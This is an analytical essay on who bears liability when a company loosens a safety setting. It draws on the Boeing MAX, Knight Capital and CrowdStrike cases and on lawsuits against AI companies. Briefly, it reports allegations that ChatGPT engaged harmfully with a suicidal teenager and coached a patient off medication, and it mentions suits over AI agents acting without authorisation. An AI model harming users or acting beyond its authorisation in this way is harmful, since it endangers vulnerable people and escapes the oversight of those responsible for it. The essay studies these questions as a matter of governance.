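The FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking of a new aircraft on its behalf, although the manufacturer still pays them. Boeing sought an amended certificate for the 737 MAX instead of a new one because the MAX was a new version of a plane the FAA had approved long ago. It was the twelfth such version, according to the House transportation committee's preliminary findings, *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020).

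Boeing did not submit a new formal safety assessment of MCAS after raising the limit. The FAA later explained that the change hadn't triggered one because it did not affect high-speed cruise, which the agency considered the most critical phase of flight. This had some logic, since the same movement of the tail has less effect at low speed. But the danger came from the larger movement combined with the single sensor and the repeated commands, and the explanation addressed only the larger movement. AVweb's *Review Panel* reported that MCAS "was not evaluated as a complete and integrated function".

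Under the test that American nuclear plants use, Boeing would have had to ask whether dropping the acceleration condition caused more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of a malfunction, and the honest answer would probably have been yes.

The FAA asked a panel of aviation regulators from several countries to examine how it had approved the 737 MAX. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the FAA had too few specialists on the project and that they knew too little about MCAS, according to Insurance Journal (2019). The panel also saw signs that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on employees who held FAA authority to approve design changes. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that the FAA's "limited involvement" left it unable to assess properly how Boeing proposed to certify MCAS.

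A year later, the majority staff of the House committee published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The panel had found that Boeing did not adequately brief regulators, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019), but the House report concluded that the company had deceived them. Its main evidence included a simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds, and the company did not tell the FAA about the session.

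Better forms and more meetings can fix a poor briefing, but they won't help much if a company wants to hide something. The House report came from one party's staff, so it calls for some caution, although the international panel also concluded that delegation had gone wrong.

The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the stronger MCAS, but key certification engineers and the people who set pilot training did not. OpenAI had a similar problem when it restarted its evaluations in July 2026.

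### The pilot, the company and the directors

Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, dealt with the FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed. In March 2016 he asked the group to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and it agreed. That November, after seeing MCAS operate at low speed in a simulator, he wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)".

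Prosecutors charged Forkner with fraud in 2021 for not correcting what he had told the FAA. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change and that the government was making him a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. The verdict means that prosecutors didn't prove fraud beyond reasonable doubt, but it doesn't establish how much he knew. Forkner had described MCAS to the regulator but had not designed it or approved the larger limit, and the government prosecuted none of the people who had.

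Boeing had already settled in January 2021, when the Justice Department charged it with conspiring to defraud the United States but agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company kept certain promises. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines and $243.6 million of it as a criminal fine. It also admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, though a jury later declined to convict on that account of events.

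Two days before Boeing's three-year deferred prosecution agreement ended, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in mid-flight. Prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme, and in July 2024 the company agreed to plead guilty. A judge rejected the plea deal that December, partly because of its terms for choosing an independent monitor. In 2025 the government offered to drop the case in exchange for further payments and safety spending. The judge dismissed it in November, almost five years after the proceedings began, and Boeing was not convicted.

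Shareholders also sued Boeing's directors in Delaware, on the company's behalf, for failing to oversee safety. They alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not discuss it regularly, and that managers had no set duty to report safety problems to the board. In September 2021 the judge, Morgan Zurn, let the main claim against the directors go ahead. At that stage she had to assume the allegations were true, so her decision did not establish them.

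The directors settled two months later for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing, which also agreed to appoint a director with experience in aviation safety. Shareholders had accused the directors of having no reliable way to hear about things like the 2.5 degrees, a failure that a board can correct before anything goes wrong. The claim did not depend on showing that the directors knew about that figure.

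Congress changed the rules on delegation in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts on its behalf at a large manufacturer, and it assigns these employees advisers from its own staff. A supervisor who interferes with the employees' work can be personally fined. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can change a plane's path without a pilot's command. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates safety findings that depend on those assumptions.

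Congress kept delegation but set tighter limits on it, much as the international panel had recommended. An AI company has the same conflict of interest when it asks a product team's own engineers to judge whether a looser filter needs review. It could copy the rule on interference fairly easily.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital's failure involved a much smaller change and lasted 45 minutes. The facts below come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. Knight agreed to the order in a settlement without admitting or denying the findings.

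In 2012 Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. Its order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight wrote new code for the router so that its customers could join a programme starting at the New York Stock Exchange on 1 August. A setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg would now switch on the new code.

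Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. The function was supposed to keep sending small orders until a counter showed that it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. From then on, if anything activated the old function, it would keep sending orders even after the customer's order was filled.

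Technicians began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. One of them missed the eighth server. Nobody checked his work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. Installing the code gradually didn't reveal the mistake, because the new code had no real orders to process until the exchange's programme started.

Before the market opened on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into a large number of new ones, which led to 4 million trades.

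Senior staff could see a very large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million, but the screen didn't display the limit, and Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders. The router kept trading while the technology team tried to find the fault. The team made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This returned those servers to an earlier version that contained the fault, and they began running Power Peg as well.

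By the time Knight stopped the router, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in some companies and sold short about $3.15 billion in others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

### Why the SEC penalised the firm

The market access rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to maintain controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks. Compliance therefore depends on a broker's controls, whether or not a mistake occurs. The SEC found that Knight had been in breach for over a year.

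The SEC focused on the last point at which Knight could have stopped a bad order. Knight had several controls earlier in the process, but nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no automatic limit covered the whole firm. The SEC also faulted Knight for having no procedure for installing code on the router and no guidance on when staff should disconnect a faulty system. It concluded that "a simple double-check" could have revealed the missed server.

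Knight had a warning the previous October, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to generate live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but the SEC criticised it for not considering whether other systems could send bad orders for other reasons. Companies that respond to one bad chatbot answer by adding a line to the system prompt risk the same criticism.

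The rule also requires a broker's chief executive to certify each year that its controls comply. Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. Eight senior employees had signed a report to him that contained a similar error. The SEC accepted that the error was accidental and that he believed the controls were adequate, but it still found the certificate defective.

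Knight paid a $12 million penalty and accepted a censure. It also had to hire an independent consultant and adopt the consultant's final recommendations. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was about 2.6% of what Knight had lost in the market, so it can't have been the main deterrent for other brokers. The order neither names nor sanctions the technician or the chief executive.

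Knight had no written procedure for installing code on its router, so one technician's work went live without anyone classifying the change or having to argue that it was minor.

### CrowdStrike's faster route

CrowdStrike, by contrast, had a careful release process, but a category of update skipped part of it. The company's Falcon sensor monitors customers' computers for attacks. It runs so deep inside Windows that a fault in the sensor can crash the whole computer.

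CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two routes for updates. CrowdStrike tested full versions of the sensor extensively, then released them to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The second route was for Rapid Response Content, small files that define which suspicious behaviour the sensor looks for. An automated program checked these files, but CrowdStrike did not release them in stages, and customers could not hold them back.

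CrowdStrike had a good reason to use the faster route, since attackers can strike before a staged release is complete. It accurately described the files as configuration data and "not code", but data can crash a program that isn't written to handle it.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the fault had been in the sensor since February 2024. A new type of file could specify 21 values for the sensor to compare, but the sensor supplied only 20. This made no difference for months because every file accepted anything as the 21st value, so the sensor never had to read it. All 12 automated test cases also accepted anything as the 21st value.

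On 19 July, a new file required a real comparison with the 21st value. The program that checked files was written on the assumption that this value would exist, so it approved the file. The sensor then tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike had trusted the file because of a successful stress test in March, its confidence in the checking program, and four earlier files of the same type that had worked. But none of those four had used the 21st value, so their success provided no evidence about the part that failed. Similarly, a product manager who has loosened a filter four times without complaints may have no evidence of how it handles a serious attacker, if none has tried it yet.

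CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't received it but didn't fix those that had, many of which kept crashing each time they restarted. It took until 29 July for about 99% of sensors to come back online.

The company then corrected the number of values, added a check that stops the sensor reading past the end of the list, and began testing every field with real comparisons. It also hired two outside firms to review its code. Most importantly, it now releases new files to a small group of machines first and to larger groups only if nothing goes wrong, and customers can choose when and where to accept them.

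In November 2025, the web services company Cloudflare had its worst outage in six years after a change to a configuration file. Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* calls the change "minor and seemingly innocuous". A filter threshold is also configuration, so an AI company that rolls out only its new models in stages would run the same risk.

### The lawsuits against CrowdStrike

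Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while United cancelled about 1,500, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). Delta put its losses at more than $500 million and sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024, alleging gross negligence, breach of contract and computer trespass, among other claims. CrowdStrike sued Delta in turn and has blamed the slow recovery on Delta's own systems and refusal of help.

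The trespass claim concerns who was entitled to call the update minor. Delta argued that it had turned off automatic updates and had never agreed to this one. If a court accepts that, CrowdStrike could not remove the need for Delta's consent by classifying the file as a type of update that didn't require it. In May 2025 a judge let Delta pursue most of its case. The two sides were still exchanging evidence in March 2026, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, the legal note in CrowdStrike's annual report. The case was still pending in June.

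Other claimants have had less success. Shareholders alleged that CrowdStrike and its executives had misled them about the company's testing, and quoted former employees who said it had no quality assurance team. A federal judge dismissed the case in January 2026. He found two of the company's statements questionable but saw no strong sign of intent to defraud, as Newsmax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026) reports. The shareholders did not appeal. Because the case was about whether CrowdStrike had defrauded investors, the ruling gives little guidance on whether the company had tested its updates properly.

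Stranded passengers lost their suit over the CrowdStrike outage because a federal law that deregulated airlines blocked their claims. *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit* (Curley, 2026) reports that an appeals court also rejected their case, and that in September 2026 one passenger asked the Supreme Court to hear it. People harmed by a change may therefore have no claim against the company that made it if they were not its customers.

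Shareholders have also sued CrowdStrike's officers and directors on the company's behalf. Courts put those suits on hold until the investors' fraud case ended, so no court has yet decided whether the board should have known that one kind of update skipped the staged release.

### Where liability fell

| Case | Who could treat the change as minor | Individuals | The firm | Directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
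| Boeing | Boeing, with some of its employees acting for the FAA | A jury acquitted the technical pilot | Paid more than $2.5 billion; no conviction | Settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid |
| Knight Capital | In effect, the technician who installed it | The SEC's order names none | Paid a $12 million penalty | The SEC's order names none |
| CrowdStrike | CrowdStrike, whose release rules exempted such files from staging | A judge dismissed the fraud claims against executives | Delta's suit was pending in June 2026 | Suits on hold as of March 2026 |

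In the delegation experiments, people mostly punished whoever made the last real choice, but regulators and courts did not do so in these cases. The SEC treated the missing second check at Knight as the firm's failure, though it could easily have described the loss as one technician's mistake. Prosecutors pursued an individual at Boeing and lost. Firms are easier to hold liable partly because they have money and often prefer to settle. Several of these outcomes are therefore settlements, which don't show what a court would have decided.

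All three firms could also make the change without convincing anyone outside the company that it was minor. Boeing had the most outside supervision, but the regulator depended on Boeing to tell it what had changed.

### What three disasters cannot show

Investigators examined these changes because they went badly wrong. Nobody held hearings about the many other changes that Boeing, Knight and CrowdStrike made successfully under the same rules, and nobody investigates the attacks that CrowdStrike stopped because its files reached customers within minutes. Staged release probably lets some attacks succeed before the files reach every customer, and we can't learn about those attacks by studying outages.

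Hindsight also makes the missing safeguard look more reliable than it would have been. A second technician at Knight could have noticed that the eighth server had been missed, but he could have glanced at a list and approved it. Nuclear inspectors checked the paperwork for San Onofre's steam generators and accepted it.

An AI company can get better evidence from its own records if it includes the changes that went well. Suppose it made 1,000 changes to its filters, ten caused trouble, and four of those ten had skipped a second check. If 40 of the 1,000 changes skipped the check, 10% of those went wrong, compared with about 0.6% of the others. If 400 skipped it, the failure rate was 1% in both groups, so the check made no visible difference. Someone who investigated only the ten failures couldn't distinguish between these two cases.

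## Who is liable when a change to an AI system causes harm

A person harmed after a company loosens a filter has several possible defendants, including the employee who made the change, the manager who approved it, the executives and directors, the company itself, and sometimes a business customer that altered the settings. No court appears to have found yet that a change to a chatbot's safety settings caused an injury, so lawyers have to reason from cases in other industries, such as bus transport, ice cream and banking.

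### The employee, the manager and the employer

Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for a wrong that its employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The employee is usually liable too but has far less money. California requires employers to reimburse staff for most losses they incur doing their work, so an engineer there who made an honest mistake should rarely have to pay.

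An employer can't usually avoid liability by showing that it had forbidden the act. In an English case of 1862, *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company*, a driver pulled his bus across the road to block a rival's. His employer had given him written orders not to race or obstruct other buses, but it still had to pay for the damage because he was doing the company's work, even though he did it badly.

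The employer's defence is stronger if the employee was acting for his own purposes. An auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, angry about a disciplinary warning, published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because the auditor was pursuing a vendetta against the company. American courts make a similar distinction, though where they draw it varies by state.

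xAI called the May 2025 change to Grok's prompt "unauthorized", but the important question is why the person made it. Someone trying to improve the product or please a superior would resemble the bus driver, while someone trying to embarrass the company would resemble the auditor. Even in the auditor's situation, a person harmed by the change could argue that xAI was itself negligent because it had left a way around its own review.

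Unlike a commander under army doctrine, a manager answers in court only for what she did or failed to do, such as approving a change she should have known was dangerous. She is not vicariously liable for her staff, because their employer is the company.

### Directors and officers

Many large American companies, including OpenAI, are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have developed a duty of oversight for directors. In the *Caremark* case of 1996, a judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. Directors breach this duty if they make no real effort to set one up, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. Carelessness isn't enough to breach it, and the judge called this possibly the hardest claim in corporate law to win.

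For more than twenty years, few claimants got past the first stage. That changed somewhat in 2019 with *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Three people died after its products spread listeria. Managers had received positive tests for the bacteria in earlier years, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. Delaware's Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors because food safety was essential to a company that made only food. Boeing's directors faced the same kind of claim two years later.

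In January 2023, a Delaware judge extended the duty to officers, the executives who run a company day to day. Shareholders of McDonald's had sued its former head of human resources for ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The judge held that an officer must watch for serious problems within his own area and report them upwards. A head of safety would therefore have to report a pattern of unapproved filter changes, while a head of sales might not. Like directors, officers are liable only if they acted in bad faith. The McDonald's case ended in March 2023 without anyone paying. The judge found that the directors had responded to the harassment, so it was up to them whether to sue the executive.

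A board that never asks about loosened safety settings runs some risk of liability under these cases, since safety is arguably as central to a chatbot maker as preventing listeria is to an ice cream maker. The risk is greater if the company has promised in its published framework to keep a filter at a certain standard, because breaking that promise may violate California law, and oversight claims mostly concern legal compliance. As in the Boeing case, however, any money recovered goes to the company, not to the injured person.

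### Named managers in British finance

After the financial crisis of 2008, a British parliamentary commission found that top bankers had dodged accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Britain responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists what he or she must answer for. The firm also keeps a map of how these responsibilities fit together, so that a regulator can spot gaps.

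Under the regime's duty of responsibility, regulators can penalise a manager if they prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the part of the business where this happened, and that the manager didn't take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. Parliament first wanted managers to prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped this requirement before it took effect.

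Managers may delegate under the regime, but they must choose a suitable person and supervise how that person uses the authority. A head of safety who lets a product manager adjust a filter should do much the same.

Regulators have fined few people under the regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. A case at the bank TSB is more relevant. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system and locked many customers out. Five years later, regulators fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he hadn't made sure that the bank's IT supplier was ready. TSB itself had paid £48.65 million. Regulators brought both individual cases under the regime's conduct rules, not its duty of responsibility, so that duty remains little tested. The low number of fines could mean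 that managers have become more careful or that cases are hard to prove.

British regulators asked in 2022 whether financial firms needed a senior manager specifically for AI, and most respondents thought the existing roles were enough. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the financial regulator to explain what it expects of senior managers when AI harms customers. Proposals for AI developers have been more modest. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to put designated senior staff in charge of carrying out their safety plans.

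An AI developer could assign responsibility for safety settings in writing without a law requiring it. For example, a short statement could make the head of safety responsible for "every filter threshold on the assistant, including changes by other teams." This would prevent a later dispute over who was responsible.

### Europe's new product liability rules

Product liability lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. The claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. EU Directive 2024/2853 covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software and AI systems, whether the customer installs them or uses them over the internet.

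Manufacturers have traditionally had a defence if the defect did not exist when they first sold the product. Under the new directive, a manufacturer can't use this defence if the defect comes from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the product is still under its control. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates itself or through someone else, so a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers has control for as long as it runs the chatbot.

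If such a company releases an assistant in January with a threshold of 0.6 and raises it to 0.8 in March, a court can therefore judge the assistant's safety as it was after the change. The formal review in January doesn't protect the company. It also doesn't matter whether the person who raised the threshold had permission, because the claim is against the manufacturer and requires no proof of fault.

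A substantial modification can also bring an older product under the new rules, and the product then counts as new from the date of the modification. The directive judges whether a modification is substantial by much the same test as the EU's older product rules.

Claimants still face difficulties because the directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product merely because it had printed dangerous advice about a herbal remedy. An AI company will probably argue that a chatbot's harmful answer is also just bad advice. The claimant can reply that the software composed the answer and the company built the filter to stop it, so the defect is in the software. That reply seems persuasive when the filter has been loosened, but no court has ruled on it under the directive.

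The directive also covers only some kinds of damage, mainly death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of personal data. Someone who lost only money because of a bad answer would need another kind of claim.

### When a customer changes the settings

A business that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others becomes a manufacturer under the directive. Article 25 of the AI Act transfers a provider's duties in a similar way. But the original manufacturer's control includes changes it authorises or consents to.

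For example, a pharmacy chain might put the assistant on its own website. The vendor's settings page allows any threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, and the chain chooses 0.7. The vendor has probably consented to that change, so the vendor would remain liable as the manufacturer. If the chain's programmers bypass the filter, it becomes much easier to hold the chain liable. The chain can still escape liability for a defect in a part of the product that its change did not affect.

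Sometimes both companies are liable. The injured person can then claim the full amount from either, and the companies can divide the cost between themselves. A contract in which the chain accepts all responsibility may help the vendor recover its money from the chain, but it doesn't limit what the injured person can claim.

The chain also has its own duties to the people who use its website. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

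### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In October they amended the suit to allege that OpenAI had twice loosened its rules on self-harm before his death.

According to Raine and Raine's *First Amended Complaint*, OpenAI replaced guidelines that told ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content on 8 May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o. The new Model Spec told the assistant to give people space to feel heard, and not to "change or quit the conversation". Raine and Raine also write that on 12 February 2025, OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and dealt with it under a heading about taking extra care in risky situations.

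The change in wording is hard to dispute because the complaint reproduces the relevant passages, but its effect is less certain. The old guidelines covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which is narrower than the ban on any discussion of suicide that the family describes. In the 2024 version, OpenAI told the model to encourage people to seek support and to give them crisis resources, and in the 2025 version it still forbade the model to encourage or enable self-harm. OpenAI could reasonably have thought that a curt refusal would leave a suicidal person more alone. The family argues that the new instructions contradicted each other, because a model that must never leave a conversation can't easily avoid making a dangerous conversation worse.

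The family also points out that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. That fits their account, but he may have turned to ChatGPT more because his condition was getting worse. The dates are also uncertain, because ChatGPT may not have begun to follow a new rule on the day OpenAI published it. OpenAI's training and release records could settle this.

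The complaint also alleges that the evidence behind GPT-4o's release included a score of 100% on a test about self-harm instructions, in which testers sent one message at a time. When OpenAI later tested it with longer conversations, it allegedly scored 73.5%. If this is right, anyone who relied on the first score had learned little about conversations like Adam's.

The family's lawyers said the amendment changed the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages (Ostrovsky, 2025). The complaint also lists as defendants up to ten unidentified employees who allegedly authorised shorter safety tests or gave suicide prevention a lower priority. The family will add their names if it learns them.

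OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company argues Adam broke its terms of service, which forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm. It also says that he had reported suicidal thoughts since the age of 11, that he told ChatGPT people close to him had ignored his cries for help, and that the complaint quotes his chats selectively. The family's lawyer answered that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act. OpenAI's argument about causation is much stronger than its argument about the terms of service, which seems weak because a company that writes rules for how its model should talk to suicidal people evidently expects to have such users.

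The latest rulings are procedural. In February 2026 a judge grouped 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI for joint handling in California (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). In August another judge approved the claimants' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). In April a judge refused to dismiss a related federal suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, but decided only that it could run alongside a state case about the same deaths (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

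A suit from October 2026 concerns Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy and died after ChatGPT allegedly gave her a plan for coming off her medication. Her parents argue that OpenAI's rulebook made copyright a firm limit but let users override its guidance on medical advice, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. If a court agrees, a strict setting for one kind of request could help prove that the company could have set another just as strictly. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and noted that it had since withdrawn the model.

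### Suits over what executives decided

In February 2026 an attacker in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, six of them at a school. OpenAI's systems had flagged the alleged attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June for "gun violence activity and planning". The company closed the account but did not tell the police, and she opened another.

NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes thirty suits by people who were at the school. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's own investigators recommended telling the police, that the department responsible for public relations overruled them, and that Altman ratified the department's decision. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the department's head was involved and said public relations played no part. Altman has apologised for not alerting the police,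 which is not the same as admitting legal liability.

The dispute has the same form as one over a filter, although OpenAI had not loosened a setting here. Specialists allegedly recommended the more cautious option, and someone senior allegedly decided against it. One complaint makes its central claim "on information and belief", which lawyers write when they think something is true but don't yet have direct proof.

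OpenAI first asked the court to dismiss seven earlier suits, arguing that a Canadian court would be a better place to hear them. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI also argued in November that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats. British Columbia has also sued, alleging negligence and an unsafe design, according to TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

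Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, was sued along with Google over the death of a 14-year-old in Florida. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the suit proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. In January 2026 both companies agreed to settle this and similar cases, so no jury decided who was responsible.

Meta has lost a case brought by New Mexico, mostly over its social networks. A jury ordered it to pay $375 million for misrepresenting how safe its platforms were. In August 2026 a judge added $567 million after finding that the platforms were a public nuisance, meaning that they harmed the public at large, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026). The state had also alleged that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg rejected safeguards that his staff recommended for Meta's companion chatbots,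 and Meta accused the state of picking documents selectively. The judge's order requires Meta to stop children in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its chatbots, as Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* reports. No employee may loosen this safety setting there for five years, unless Meta wins its planned appeal.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the test conditions behind the Hugging Face breach. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the state's allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" once the company chose to test, without proper oversight, models it knew to be dangerous. OpenAI responded that it had acted thoroughly and openly, and that it was being singled out for a problem all the main laboratories have, according to TV3's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*. Days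 earlier, four campaign groups had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX over unauthorised acts by AI agents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order rather than compensation, so the groups don't need to show that a particular change injured a particular person.

### What evidence decides such cases

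A claimant must usually prove that the harm would not have happened without the change. Suppose a company raised the score at which its classifier blocks a message from 0.6 to 0.8. If the harmful message scored 0.5, the old setting would also have let it through, so the change did not cause the harm. If it scored 0.74, the old setting would have blocked it. The company can check this in minutes if it has kept the scores and a dated log of its settings. If it has kept neither, it will need expert witnesses to argue the point.

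Who approved a change to a safety filter can alter what a company pays for resulting harm by millions of dollars. In California, courts can award punitive damages, which punish the defendant, on top of compensation for the victim. They can normally award them against a company for an employee's act only if an officer, a director or a manager with real power over company policy took part in the act, authorised it or ratified it afterwards.

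A written objection shows that the company knew of a danger, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer conversations to memos. But it can also help the defence. If a tester warned that a threshold of 0.7 was too loose, and the head of safety ran more tests and wrote down why she disagreed, the record shows that she took care. A company without a record may have to rely on what witnesses remember years later.

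Courts can penalize anyone who destroys records once a lawsuit is likely. Under the EU directive, a court can order a company to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible, and will presume the product was defective if the company refuses.

Staff may also worry that tightening a filter after an accident will look like an admission of fault. In American federal courts, a claimant generally can't use later repairs to prove negligence or a defect. California's courts, however, admit such evidence in product liability cases that don't depend on negligence.

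### Whether personal liability makes staff hide changes

An engineer who could lose her house over a filter setting has a reason to hide her changes or refuse to make any. Nobody can trace harm to a hidden change, and if she refuses to make changes, the filter keeps blocking pharmacists and a setting that should be tighter stays loose. Senior people might also push the decision down to someone who can't refuse it, as participants did in the blame experiments.

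American pilots can report their own unintentional violations to a confidential programme run by NASA, and the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty if they file within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. An AI company could similarly promise not to punish anyone who promptly reports an honest mistake, while treating a concealed change as misconduct even if it causes no harm.

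The British regime avoids part of the problem because it applies to senior managers, who set the bounds, and their liability depends on whether they took reasonable steps. A manager who refuses to decide can also fail that test, because doing nothing may be unreasonable. Most firms that a regulator surveyed for a 2020 review said the regime had improved behaviour, although firms have an incentive to tell their regulator this.

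These replies don't fully answer the objection. If judges and regulators decide with hindsight what was reasonable, careful people may still turn down the job of head of safety, and a company will fill it with someone who worries less.

### The day-20 change under three versions of the facts

Suppose on day 25 the assistant gives a user precise help with poisoning a relative, who survives and sues. The user has committed a crime and is liable. The company will say that the user's crime, not its filter, caused the injury. That argument is weak if the filter was meant to stop people like him.

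In one version, the head of safety reran the review's tests on day 20, the assistant passed, and she raised the threshold to 0.7, as her authority allowed. The filter then let through the harmful message, which scored 0.65. She and the engineer who entered the number were probably not negligent, so a negligence claim in the United States would be hard to win. A product liability claim might succeed, especially in Europe, if the court finds that people were entitled to expect a safer assistant. The company would have to pay even though everyone there had followed the rules. That is reasonable because the company also earned the revenue from the looser filter.

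Now suppose the product manager, tired of complaints, used an old password to raise the threshold to 0.8 without asking, and the message scored 0.74. Like the bus driver, she broke an order while trying to do her job, so the company would probably be vicariously liable for her negligence. The company was also negligent if it had left her with a password that let her exceed her authority. She could be personally liable, but the company would pay the damages. It could fairly dismiss her, though it should also ask who was responsible for the passwords. Punitive damages are unlikely unless someone senior found out and let the change stand.

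In the last version, the tests showed that the filter would miss twice as many dangerous questions at 0.8. The head of safety objected in writing, but the chief product officer overruled her to meet a growth target. The message again scored 0.74. The company is liable, and punitive damages are possible because an officer made the decision. The chief product officer could be personally liable to the victim because he ordered the change himself. The head of safety's memo protects her, at least if she also reported the matter to the chief executive. The directors are probably safe if they had a working system for hearing about such disputes and this one never reached them. If her memo was in their papers on day 22 and they chose to ignore it, shareholders would have a case against them too.
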